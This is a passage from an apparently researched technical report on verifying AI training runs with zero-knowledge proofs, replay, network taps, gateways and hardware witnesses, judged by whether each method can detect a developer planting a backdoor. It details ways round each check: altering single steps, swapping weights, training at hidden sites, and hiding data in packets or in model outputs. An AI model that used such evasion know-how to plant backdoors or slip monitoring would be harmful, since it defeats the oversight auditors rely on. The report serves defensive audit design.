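The auditor learns little beyond the fact that the statement is true. The weights, data, gradients and optimizer state stay hidden, but the architecture is usually revealed because the equations depend on it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Like replay, a zero-knowledge proof would accept backdoor documents in the declared data, but here the data is hidden, so the auditor can't search it for them. Instead, the auditor has to choose a question in advance and ask the developer to prove the answer. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did this for copyright by proving that no image in a training set of about 1,000 flower images closely resembled a rights holder's image. The audit cost \$108, or about 10 cents per image. This kind of audit works only for problems the auditor can describe precisely, so it can't find a backdoor whose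 trigger is unknown.

Soundness depends on several assumptions. Many of the commitments are secure only if computing discrete logarithms is infeasible, and a large quantum computer would make it feasible. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, the developer usually replaces the auditor's random choices with the output of a hash function, and the security argument relies on treating that function as truly random. Some systems also need a one-time setup whose secrets must be destroyed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could use an existing setup with more than 75 contributors, which is secure as long as at least one of them was honest.

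Liang and colleagues put the chance of a false statement passing in their system at about one in $2^{127}$ if these assumptions hold. Someone who later learned to compute discrete logarithms could forge new proofs, but the old commitments would still reveal nothing about the weights, because their secrecy doesn't depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. A proof that the auditor received before then would also remain good evidence.

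### From logistic regression to language models

In 2023, Garg and colleagues built the first practical system for proving training in zero knowledge. It worked for logistic regression, a simple model with no hidden layers. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024), by a member of that group, describes a proof of training on a 4-gigabyte dataset. Producing the proof took about 4,000 times as much computation as the training, and the proof was less than a tenth the size of the data.

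Later systems moved to neural networks and then to adapters for language models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as VeriLoRA, proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also covers LoRA and adds recursion. The table gives the main measurements, with those for Garg and colleagues and for Kaizen taken from a comparison by Liang and colleagues.

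| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | 10 min for the whole training | 350 MB | 30 s |
| Sun and colleagues, zkDL | 8-layer network, 10 million weights | Under 1 s per step | Grows slowly with the number of steps | Grows slowly with the number of steps |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | 47.5 to 328 s per image | 9 kB per image | 0.01 s per image |
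| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 882 s per step | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 0.13 s |
| Liao and colleagues, zkLoRA | OPT-13B, adapters only | 249 s per step, plus 554 s for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA adapters of rank 8 or 16 | 16.8 to 31.2 s per step | 4 to 6 MB for the whole run | Under 0.2 s |

(An early version of the Kaizen paper gave slightly different figures, with 22 minutes per step and a proof of 1.36 megabytes.)

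The number of weights is a poor guide to proving time. Kaizen and zkDL both handled networks with about 10 million weights, yet Kaizen took roughly 900 times as long per step. Part of the difference is probably that Kaizen's network, VGG-11, is convolutional and uses each weight at many positions in an image. Kaizen also has to join every step's proof to the earlier ones.

zkLoRA raises the model size from 10 million weights to 13 billion, but training changes only the small adapter matrices. The proof still has to cover the frozen layers, because the data and gradients pass through them, but it leaves out the gradients and updates for the frozen weights. Each training step used a single example. Proving one example, including the commitments, took about 13 minutes on one A100 graphics chip, so proving fine-tuning on 10,000 examples would take about three months.

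*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties the proof to declared data more closely than the others do. Before training, the developer registers a manifest that lists the data sources, licenses, filtering rules, optimizer settings and the method for choosing batches. Every example carries tags, and the developer can prove that training stayed within a quota, such as at most 5,000 medical examples per epoch, without revealing which examples it used.

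Batches come from a sampler with two modes. In the public mode, the auditor knows the seed, works out which examples belong in each batch and checks them against the dataset's Merkle root. In the private mode, the developer hides which examples were chosen and proves only that each one belongs to the committed dataset. The seed also stays secret, so unless the developer committed to it beforehand, the auditor can't rule out that the developer tried several seeds and picked a convenient one. The paper suggests mixing the modes, for example by making every tenth epoch public.

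A more serious weakness is that the system accepts each weight within a tolerance, to allow for approximations in softmax and fixed-point arithmetic. Its default precision is 14 binary digits after the point, so the smallest unit is about 0.00006. If the tolerance were only one unit, a developer could still shift a weight by up to 0.6 over 10,000 steps and pass the check at every step. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues avoid this by fixing the rounding rule, so that each calculation has only one correct result. An auditor who cares about exclusivity should require a fixed rounding rule too.

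### What a long run would cost

At Kaizen's rate of 882 seconds per step, proving a million steps one after another would take about 28 years. Once training is over, the developer has all the checkpoints and could prove different steps on different machines, so 10,000 machines could produce the individual proofs in about a day. The obstacle is the total computation, which is this large even for a model with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images.

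The zkLoRA figures give a better idea of what language models would need. At 13 minutes per sequence, proving the pretraining of a 13-billion-weight model on a billion sequences would take 10,000 A100 chips about two and a half years, not counting the gradients of the weights that LoRA freezes. If proving took 4,000 times as much computation as training, as it did for Garg and colleagues' logistic regression, proving a \$100 million training run would cost \$400 billion.

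These estimates are rough, and proof systems have improved quickly. Kaizen, for example, was 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs. But Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques. The overhead would have to fall by a factor of thousands before a frontier developer could consider proving every step.

### Proving that the weights are near the right answer

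In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues try to avoid both the computational burden and a security problem. In most earlier systems, the developer can train with many random seeds and then prove only the run it prefers. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models that differed only in the seed. By choosing among them, a developer could reverse up to 13.4 percent of a reference model's confident predictions. Deriving the seed from a commitment to the data doesn't fully solve this problem, because a hiding commitment contains random numbers that the developer can redraw. A public random value prevents this but makes the proof depend on an outside source.

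They therefore ignore the training process and prove that the final weights $w$ are close to the best possible weights $w^*$ for the declared data. This is possible without knowing $w^*$ when the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward by at least some amount $m$ in every direction. Then

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{m}$$

A small gradient shows that the lowest point is near. The value of $m$ is often unknown, but if the loss is convex, adding a common penalty on large weights, $(\lambda/2)\|w\|^2$, ensures that $m$ is at least $\lambda$.

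This approach can accept a model trained on undeclared data, as the single-weight model trained on 8, 4, 6 and 2 shows. The average loss over those four examples has a gradient of $w - 5$, with $m = 1$, and is lowest at their mean, 5. Honest training ended at 3.5, which is 1.5 from the optimum. The altered run, with its undeclared 12, ended at 4.5, which is 0.5 away, so the altered model would pass a stricter test than the honest one would.

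If the auditor accepts only weights within 0.01 of the optimum, an undeclared example can't have moved them more than 0.01 from the optimum, whatever the developer did during training. For logistic regression, the predicted probability differs from that of the optimal model by at most $0.25 \times 0.01$ times the size of the input. A very large input could still produce a large difference, so an auditor worried about triggers would have to limit input size. With that limit, the check achieves much of what the exclusivity claim is meant to achieve, without any record of the training.

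The proof doesn't get longer with more training steps, and the statement to be proved was up to 246 times smaller than in the usual approach. Tan and colleagues also round every intermediate value both up and down, so rounding errors can only make the proved distance larger than the true one. They tested the method on logistic regression and support vector machines. Some neural networks can also be trained as convex problems, but a deep network's usual loss function has many low points. A gradient near zero would show only that the weights are near one of them or on a flat stretch, and many different datasets and training histories could have led there.

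### Scoring weights on questions chosen afterwards

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT works for language models but provides a weaker guarantee. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text or test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. This order prevents the developer from tuning the weights to fit the test or substituting a better model.

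The proof covers one forward pass and no training, so it takes much less computation. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, generating the proof took 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues obtained these times by measuring individual operations on synthetic numbers and adding them up, so the 131 seconds includes only the operations they covered. Committing to the weights would take about another half hour, but the developer has to do that only once per model.

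The result does not tie the weights to any training data, although the name suggests a proof of training. The developer could have used stolen text, skipped the declared data or edited the weights by hand, and the score would still be valid. A score can still be useful indirect evidence. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which training on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, so a developer who claims such training should be able to show a similar fall. However, as with any test of a finished model, a good score is no evidence against a backdoor with a secret trigger.

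Such proofs could in principle let an auditor run the memory test of Choi and colleagues without seeing the weights, since the test needs only the losses on sampled documents. For their GPT-2 run, the samples would contain about 350 million tokens. Liang and colleagues report 16 seconds for 512 tokens in a model of similar size. At that rate, the proofs would take about four months on one A100 chip. The auditor could use smaller samples, but the results would be noisier.

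### How strong a complete proof would be

A sound proof of every step would support the exclusivity claim better than any sampling. In the altered record of the one-weight model, the second checkpoint was 8, although training on the declared example should have given 4. The developer could not prove that step. An auditor who replays 1 percent of the steps has a 99 percent chance of missing a single undeclared update. With a proof of the whole run and exact rounding rules, that chance is negligible.

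Like replay, a zero-knowledge proof of training does not rule out a backdoor in the model that the run started from, or a seed that the developer picked for its outcome. The auditor still needs to read the training code and must also check the equations for mistakes, such as the forgotten range condition. The released weights must match the last commitment.

The proof also applies to training in fixed-point arithmetic, while frontier developers train in floating point on graphics chips. A developer could train a model normally and then prove a fixed-point run on the same data, but the two runs would probably produce quite different models, because rounding differences grow during training, as Jia and colleagues found. The developer would have to train in fixed point and release those weights. On small image models, this reduces accuracy only slightly. It would slow training on chips built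 for floating point, but the added computing time would be small compared with the time needed to produce the proof.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step toward removing this mismatch. In its protocol, both the developer and the auditor may round their numbers, and the proof shows that the claimed result lies within $\Delta$ of the exact one. This is harder than ordinary sumcheck. In a finite field, a false polynomial gives a wrong value at nearly every point, and any wrong value exposes it. If the auditor has to tolerate small errors, a cheater can look for a polynomial that is only slightly wrong at most points, and shrink the error a little further in each round. Das and colleagues prevent this by drawing the random points from a circle in the complex numbers, where they can bound how often a false polynomial comes close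 to the true one. They also set the permitted error at each stage by working backward from the input.

The result is a theorem, with no measured running times, and the number of digits it requires grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation. A single training step is already deep, so a developer would probably have to prove steps separately, each with its own $\Delta$. That would bring back the problem with tolerances, since an undeclared change smaller than $\Delta$ could pass at every step. Exact proofs of the floating-point operations the chips performed would avoid this weakness, but they are currently practical only for small samples of the work.

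## Evidence the developer does not control

In most of the methods described so far, the developer makes the checkpoints, hashes and proofs, and the auditor tests whether they agree. These records can agree almost perfectly without describing the run that produced the weights. Suppose a developer trains one model on the declared data and a second on undeclared data. The developer can record the first run up to some step, load the second model's weights, and then honestly record some more training on declared data. The released weights match the last hash in the record, and every step replays correctly except the one where the developer swapped the weights, which an auditor replaying a random sample of steps would probably miss.

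Outside measurements of what the machines did during training give the auditor evidence that the developer can't rewrite later. Suppose the single-weight model from the first section had trained on several machines that exchanged gradients over a cable after every step, and the auditor had a counter on the cable. The developer's record listed four steps but left out a fifth, on the data point 12. The counter would show five exchanges, so the auditor would learn of the extra step without replaying any training.

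A developer who expected this could mix the 12 into a declared batch. There would then be only four exchanges, and the auditor would have to check the contents of the right one to find anything wrong.

### Tying the record to network traffic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine a witness of this kind with zero-knowledge proofs. Their design covers the pretraining of dense models, which use every weight to process every token.

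The developer first publishes the single hash described earlier, which commits to the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification lists every operation in a training step, including the number formats and the order in which chips add numbers. The specification stays private, but the program that checks the proofs rejects any operation outside a fixed set. The auditor also commits to a secret seed, which later determines what to check.

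The developer next proves one training step. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them from the starting weights and proves in zero knowledge that the step followed the specification. Because the auditor picks the examples after the commitment, the developer can't prepare the step in advance. The proof shows that the specification describes training that the developer's machines can carry out. It provides no evidence about later steps and doesn't show that the developer drew the starting weights honestly.

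During training, the developer hashes six intermediate results in each layer at every step and adds the hashes to a chain. A model with 126 layers, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would produce 756 hashes (Merkle roots) per step. At the end of the run, the auditor signs the last link of the chain and only then reveals the seed.

A network tap hashes the traffic between machines. The stronger version is a passive device that the auditor owns and installs on the cables. The weaker version is signed software on the developer's own network cards, which is easier to deploy but requires the auditor to trust the cards. If the training repeats exactly, each step's inputs determine its traffic, so the developer can regenerate the messages for any step the auditor asks about, and their hashes must match the tap's.

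The tap and the developer use different hash functions. The tap uses SHA-256, which is fast in hardware, because it has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes per second. The developer uses a hash designed for zero-knowledge proofs for the intermediate results, because checking a SHA-256 path inside such a proof takes about 100 times as much work.

### Proving entries in the chips' own arithmetic

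When the auditor challenges a step, the developer runs it again and proves that a random sample of the numbers in it is correct. The proof covers the floating-point operations that the chips performed, including the rounding after every addition, whereas earlier systems translate training into whole-number arithmetic and prove that version.

The auditor cannot use the previous section's shortcut here, which was to check a whole matrix product at one random point. Combining the rows before multiplying gives different rounding errors than multiplying first, so the two results would differ even if the developer were honest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recompute individual entries.

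With the matrices $X$, $W$ and $Y$ from that section, the auditor might pick the lower left entry of $Y$, which is 43. The developer's proof shows that this entry, the second row of $X$, (3, 4), and the first column of $W$, (5, 7), all belong under the published Merkle roots, and that $3 \times 5 + 4 \times 7 = 43$. If one machine sent $Y$ to another, the proof also shows that 43 appears in the right place in the message that the tap hashed. The auditor verifies all of this without seeing any of the numbers.

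A developer who invented the intermediate results after the fact would have to make them fit traffic that the tap had already hashed. This is the main protection against phantom computations. The tap doesn't capture traffic between chips inside the same machine, so the developer could do small pieces of undeclared work there. The protection also depends on nobody having compromised the tap or persuaded its operator to help the developer.

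The developer has to keep the weights long enough to answer challenges. One copy for a model of this size takes about 810 gigabytes, so the proposed store of the latest 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. Keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. The developer could instead rebuild old weights by replaying from saved checkpoints, or the auditor could challenge each stretch of training before the developer deletes its weights. If the developer can't produce a requested value, the auditor must reject the record rather than request a different value. Otherwise the developer could avoid a check by claiming to have lost the data.

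### What 4,605 samples can find

By default, the auditor checks 4,605 random entries in each matrix. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that this catches a deviation in 1 percent of the entries with probability $1 - 10^{-20}$. The figure is correct, and even slightly cautious. The chance that every sample misses is

$$0.99^{4605} \approx 8 \times 10^{-21}$$

and 4,583 samples would have been enough. The chance of detection falls quickly when fewer entries differ. The table uses a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384 entries, the size of one intermediate result in Llama 3.1 405B for 2,048 tokens.

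| Share of entries altered | Number of entries | Chance of detection if the auditor checks this matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 336,000 | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 33,600 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 3,360 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 336 | 4.5% |
| One entry | 1 | 0.014% |

An undeclared batch of ordinary data changes nearly every entry of the gradient, so checking a few entries from the affected operation would reveal it. A developer trying to avoid detection could instead alter very few entries. If one entry is changed, only that entry fails the check, because all later calculations start from the changed value and are consistent with it. It's unclear how much a developer could achieve by changing so few entries.

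Replaying the step exactly would expose even one wrong entry, but someone other than the developer, or at least a machine the auditor trusts, would have to handle the weights and data.

The number of steps checked is usually the tighter limit. If the developer altered 1 percent of steps and the auditor checks 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every altered one is about 0.00004. If the developer altered only one step out of 100,000, the same audit has a 1 percent chance of checking it, no better than random replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and say the design can detect bulk cheating.

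The design works much better for rules about the total computation in a training run. A developer who wants to stay below a legal threshold might secretly use a bigger model, more data or more steps. A bigger model produces Merkle trees of the wrong shape, and the tap counts extra steps. If the developer trained on $\alpha$ times as much data as declared, $Q$ random checks of the inputs expose it with probability

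$$1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

Two checks give a 99 percent chance of catching a developer who used ten times the declared data, and 49 checks give the same chance when the excess is 10 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit of this kind would cost \$15,000 to \$25,000. For the same chance of catching one extra batch in 100,000, the formula gives about 460,000 checks, which is more than the number of training steps.

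### The dispute over cost

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that zero-knowledge methods have an overhead of about 500,000 times the training computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite this figure and themselves estimate an overhead of roughly 2 to 10 percent, with a proof of concept in about 36 months.

The two figures conflict less than they appear to. Most of the 2 to 10 percent is the slowdown from making training repeatable, and the rest is mainly hashing. The proofs add only about 0.33 percent because the auditor would ask for so few. For a 100,000-step run that costs \$100 million, the suggested mix is 10,000 proofs of single operations, 500 of single layers, 100 of six consecutive layers and 10 of full steps.

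The proofs are still extremely expensive. A full-step proof for 2,048 tokens would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost around \$14,000. If a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's costs \$100 million and processes about 16 trillion tokens, training on 2,048 of them costs little more than a cent. The proof therefore costs about a million times as much as the computation it checks, even though it covers only a sample of the entries.

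A real training step also processes millions of tokens, and each entry in a weight matrix's gradient is a sum over all of them. Proving those entries for a whole step would cost far more than \$14,000. The developer could commit to partial sums and let the auditor sample those instead, but that would give the developer another place to hide an alteration.

This is poor value for checking the exclusivity claim. Ten full-step proofs in a run of 100,000 steps give a 0.01 percent chance of catching one altered step, and the smaller proofs add little if the alteration is confined to one operation. Even at \$14,000 each, 1,000 full-step proofs would cost \$14 million for a 1 percent chance, while replaying 1,000 steps would give the same chance for about \$1 million. The proofs make sense mainly when the developer won't put the weights and data on any machine the auditor trusts.

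All of these figures are estimates, apart from the measured slowdown from repeatable training. The time per proof assumes that each chip can prove about a million basic equations per second, which the authors say may be optimistic. They list thirteen open problems and consider three of them critical:

- Nobody has proved a full training step of a language model in native floating-point arithmetic, even with only a million weights. The authors call this their riskiest milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.
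- The tap sees packets, and nobody has a stable way to match them to the numbers in the training record. NVIDIA's communication library can arrange the same numbers differently depending on its settings.
- Repeatable attention needs to become faster for long sequences.

The design also doesn't yet cover training across several data centers or mixture-of-experts models, in which a small part of the network called a router chooses which weights process each token. That is a serious gap, since these models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are already common at the frontier. The developer would have to commit to every routing choice and prove that the router made it correctly, with a fixed rule for ties. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning either. The authors suggest starting with tasks where a fixed rule scores the answers, such as whether a program passes its tests, because scoring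 then doesn't require a second model with its own training record.

Faulty chips would also cause honest developers to fail some checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would contain 100 to 1,000 undetected arithmetic errors, and nobody yet has a reliable test to distinguish them from deliberate changes.

Other assessments are more hopeful about the timetable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centers appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort to install special hardware and build a data center that both sides have checked. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) goes further and lists the origin of training data among the things that can be verified now or soon. That may be true for a claim about most of the data, but it is much too optimistic for a claim that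 no undeclared batches were used, if there were only a few.

### Other witnesses

Several other proposals place the witness somewhere else, from inside the chip to the edge of the data center.

| Witness | What it observes | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The code and data that the chip runs | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Taps between machines | Numbers that the machines exchange during training | The taps and whoever guards them |
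| Power meters | Roughly how much computing took place | The meters and a model of how much power the declared work needs |
| A gateway at the edge of the data center | Everything that enters or leaves over the network | Its own hashing device and the guards at the site |
| Taps with recomputation on each side's hardware | Network traffic, with random samples recalculated | Its own computers and the guards at the site |
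| Staff | Instructions, plans and unusual work | The willingness of insiders to talk |

The chip is best placed to detect an undeclared update. Baker and colleagues describe how its security features could produce signed certificates recording the code and data used to produce a model. These certificates could help rule out undeclared updates only if the chip also prevented the developer from running work without a certificate or deleting one afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

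However, such hardware has a worrying security record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. A government developer could devote far more resources to breaking the chips, which it keeps in its own buildings. The auditor may also distrust the country where the chips were designed or made. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom chips built for verification would take six to ten years.

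Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can inspect them and keep them simple, but they collect less information. Baker and colleagues expect measurements such as power use to be suitable only where a fairly large margin of error is acceptable. One extra step in a run of 100,000 adds 0.001 percent to the computation, which no power meter would reveal. Taps that capture all communication between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, and they are useless if the traffic is encrypted and the developer keeps the key.

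### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at the edge of the data center that hashes all traffic in and out. The auditor receives only the hashes, but can later ask the developer to produce the data behind any of them and show that declared work accounts for it.

The gateway has no chip that both sides must trust. The auditor's device computes the hashes, and a glass splitter in the optical fiber sends the developer a copy of everything the device transmits. The developer recomputes the hashes to check that the device is sending nothing else. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to one, both reveal them, and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result. The gateway also overwrites unused packet fields and releases packets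 on a fixed schedule, because a developer could hide messages in the fields or the timing.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving the data center, but Cankaya and colleagues say it doesn't directly prevent such work inside. This is a significant limit for a training audit because the developer could alter the weights inside and then send them out as the declared model. The gateway would help only if the auditor replayed the altered step or found undeclared data in the incoming traffic.

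The data would be hard to find, because enough for a backdoor can fit in less than a megabyte and Cankaya and colleagues don't try to limit hidden messages in incoming traffic. Outgoing traffic is also hard to control while the outputs of AI models aren't exactly reproducible. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a developer could hide about 0.1 bit in each token of a model's output. A cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making outputs exactly reproducible would mostly prevent this. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

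### Recomputing on hardware from both sides

Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) builds on the gateway to propose a plan for rival states that assume the worst of each other. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The plan does not rely on any chip that the states would all have to trust, because researchers have shown how to plant a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

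Taps send hashes to the auditor, who later selects a random sample. The developer feeds the data behind the sampled hashes into a sealed room on its own site, so nothing confidential leaves. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Every cluster recomputes the work, and a result can leave only if they all agree. A single dishonest cluster can therefore block a result but can't falsify it.

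Fast AI chips are too complex for either side to fully trust, so Cankaya has a much simpler device supervise them. The simple device gives the fast chip the inputs but withholds the output that the developer claimed, so a compromised chip can't just copy it.

This arrangement suits training audits better than the gateway alone because the recomputation can include training steps, but it requires heavy monitoring. Guards, cameras and sensors have to monitor who enters the data center, which devices they touch and whether the machines emit suspicious radio signals. The monitored area may have to contain the whole training cluster. The alternative is to tap the very fast links inside the cluster, probably recording only a random sample of the traffic.

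Cankaya also suggests filling a machine's memory with random data and checking that all of it is there, which leaves no room for anything else. An auditor could use this before training to clear out hidden data or weights. The process would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives.

As elsewhere, sampling can miss a small number of altered steps. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of the work was misreported. In a run of 100,000 steps, that could still be 100 altered steps, and four were enough to plant the backdoor in Pythia. Cankaya's backup plan is to replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

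### Showing that a site is not training

For data centers that only run finished models, the auditor may not need a training record. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a test for a property that running a model naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. It argues that a data center could not pass the test while doing frontier training, even with a training method designed to pass it. The developer can keep serving customers and doesn't have to reveal confidential information.

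This test could stop a developer from using a declared site for a large secret run, but it doesn't show where a particular model's weights came from. It also targets frontier training. A short fine-tuning job that adds a backdoor takes much less computation, so a pass would be only weak evidence that no such job was run.

### Sites that nobody declared

The auditor has to know where the chips are before any technical witness described here can be installed. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their gateway.

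A developer with a hidden site still can't directly falsify the record of a declared run, since the released weights must match the last hash, but can do nearly all the cheating out of sight. The developer could compute the exact weight changes for a backdoor at the hidden site, bring them to the declared one, and apply them in a single step. The taps would record little besides that step. The developer could also copy the finished weights to the hidden site, train them further, and deploy the altered model. The auditor would notice this only by checking that the deployed model still matches the record.

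Baker and colleagues suggest looking for hidden sites by tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction, supported by inspections and satellite images. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Future chips could also be built to stop working without regular permission, but that again depends on hardware that the owner can't tamper with.

People are the other source of evidence. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites, and whistleblowers can report them. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, so a run on that scale would be hard to keep secret. They warn that this protection will weaken as AI does more of the work. It is already weak against a small alteration, which might need only a few loyal employees.

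Baker and colleagues study only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but altering a model can take far less computing. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contain about one 37-millionth as many tokens as a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. If the developer needed a thousand times that much data, training on it would take about 270 of the 10 million chip-hours that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for the full run, so a few dozen undeclared chips could do it overnight.

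## A worked audit of a frontier model

This section illustrates an audit of a dense model with 405 billion weights that took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. Both figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report. Meta planned 1,200,000 steps of 16 million tokens each for the main stage of training, and the example rounds this to one million steps. In the example, the developer published commitments to the data, code and seeds beforehand and made the training repeatable. The auditor has the same type of chip, in a room that both sides guard.

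### What the record and the replays cost

At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes. To resume training, the auditor also needs a more precise copy of the weights (four bytes each) and AdamW's two running averages (eight bytes together). A full checkpoint therefore takes up 14 bytes per weight.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| One copy of the weights | 810 GB |
| One full checkpoint | 5.7 TB |
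| A checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 5.7 PB |
| A checkpoint at every step | 5,700 PB |
| Training time for one segment of 1,000 steps | 1.6 hours on 16,384 chips |
| Replay of ten segments | 264,000 chip-hours, or about \$1 million |

The times assume 400 trillion operations per second for each chip, the speed Meta reports, and the cost assumes a \$100 million run. Storage is not much of an obstacle for a thousand checkpoints, which would fill about 2.4 percent of the 240 petabytes in Meta's cluster. Writing each one would take around three seconds. Saving a checkpoint at every step would need 24 times as much storage as the cluster had.

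Meta must have saved checkpoints more often than every 1,000 steps anyway. Its run stopped 466 times in 54 days, yet it spent more than 90 percent of that time on useful training. Each stop therefore took up at most 17 minutes on average, including the work lost since the last checkpoint. If a stop loses half an interval on average, the interval can't have been much longer than half an hour, or about 350 steps. The developer in the example could keep every third checkpoint for the auditor and delete the others.

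The auditor draws ten of the 1,000 segments at random and replays them, which takes 1 percent of the training computation. The chance of drawing a tampered segment is 1 percent if the developer tampered with one and 65 percent if the developer tampered with a hundred. To have a 95 percent chance of catching tampering in a single segment, the auditor would need to replay 950 segments, which would cost about \$95 million. The ten replays would take 11 days on 1,024 chips, but results from a cluster of that size will match the record exactly only if the developer fixed the order of additions across chips.

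At this scale, the memory test of Choi and colleagues needs a much smaller fraction of the data, because its accuracy depends on the number of documents sampled rather than their share of the total. A segment here contains 16 billion tokens, so sampling 1 percent would give the auditor far more than needed. About 1,600 documents per segment should be enough to estimate the share of skipped data to within a few percentage points.

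### Mismatches in an honest record

Exact replay will probably fail at least once even if the developer is honest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about one undetected hardware error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. They assumed a run of 10 million chip-hours, but at the speed Meta reports, this run would take 26 million, which implies 260 to 2,600 errors. The ten replayed segments would contain 3 to 26 of them on average. Even at the lower error rate, all ten would match exactly only about 7 percent of the time.

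Meta attributed just six of its interruptions to silent data corruption, whereas these rates predict 200 to 2,000 errors over the same 54 days. Its chips may have been more reliable than average. But such an error interrupts a run only if it is detected, so six is probably a large undercount.

If the developer hashed the weights at every step, the auditor can find the first step that differs, repeat it on other chips, and continue from the recorded state. This confines the mismatch to one step but doesn't explain it. A single wrong number can spread through the gradient to most of the weights, as an undeclared batch does, so counting the altered weights won't show which of the two caused the mismatch. An auditor who replayed the whole run might find hundreds of unexplained steps, and an undeclared update could be among them. The odds below are therefore the odds of seeing a mismatch, and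 showing that someone caused it deliberately would take more evidence.

### Five ways to alter the model

| Alteration | Most useful check | Chance of noticing it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in the declared data | Search of the data | None from replay; unknown from a search | Poison that resembles ordinary text |
| Undeclared update during the run | Random replay | 1% for one segment, 65% for a hundred | Anything in the other segments |
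| Change after the last checkpoint | Hash of the released weights | Almost certain | Changes made before the last hash |
| Post-training outside the record | Replay of a separate post-training record | None without such a record | The data and purpose of the extra training |
| Deployment of other weights | Recomputation of random answers | Depends on how many answers they affect | Answers missing from the log |

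#### Poison in the declared data

Neither replay nor a zero-knowledge proof would flag harmful documents in the declared data, so the auditor has to search the data itself.

An auditor could not realistically find poisoned documents by reading a random sample. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the dataset has about 16 billion documents. Suppose 250 are poisoned, the number that worked in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, though nobody knows whether 250 would be enough for a model this large. For a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, the auditor would have to read about 190 million documents, which would take one person roughly 1,600 working years at a minute per document.

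A language model with 8 billion weights could read all 16 trillion tokens in about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or two thirds of the computation for the ten replays. The search is limited because the auditor has to describe what the model should look for. If the model wrongly flagged one document in 10,000, it would return 1.6 million harmless documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. It could also miss the poison entirely, since a trigger can be something as ordinary as a file path.

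Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a version for private data, in which the developer proves that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the dataset. The proof uses a random sample and a standard statistical bound, under which 1.5 million documents would be enough to estimate the share to within 0.1 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. But 0.1 percent of this dataset is 16 million documents, so the method can support a claim such as "almost no biology papers" but can't rule out a backdoor planted with fewer documents than that.

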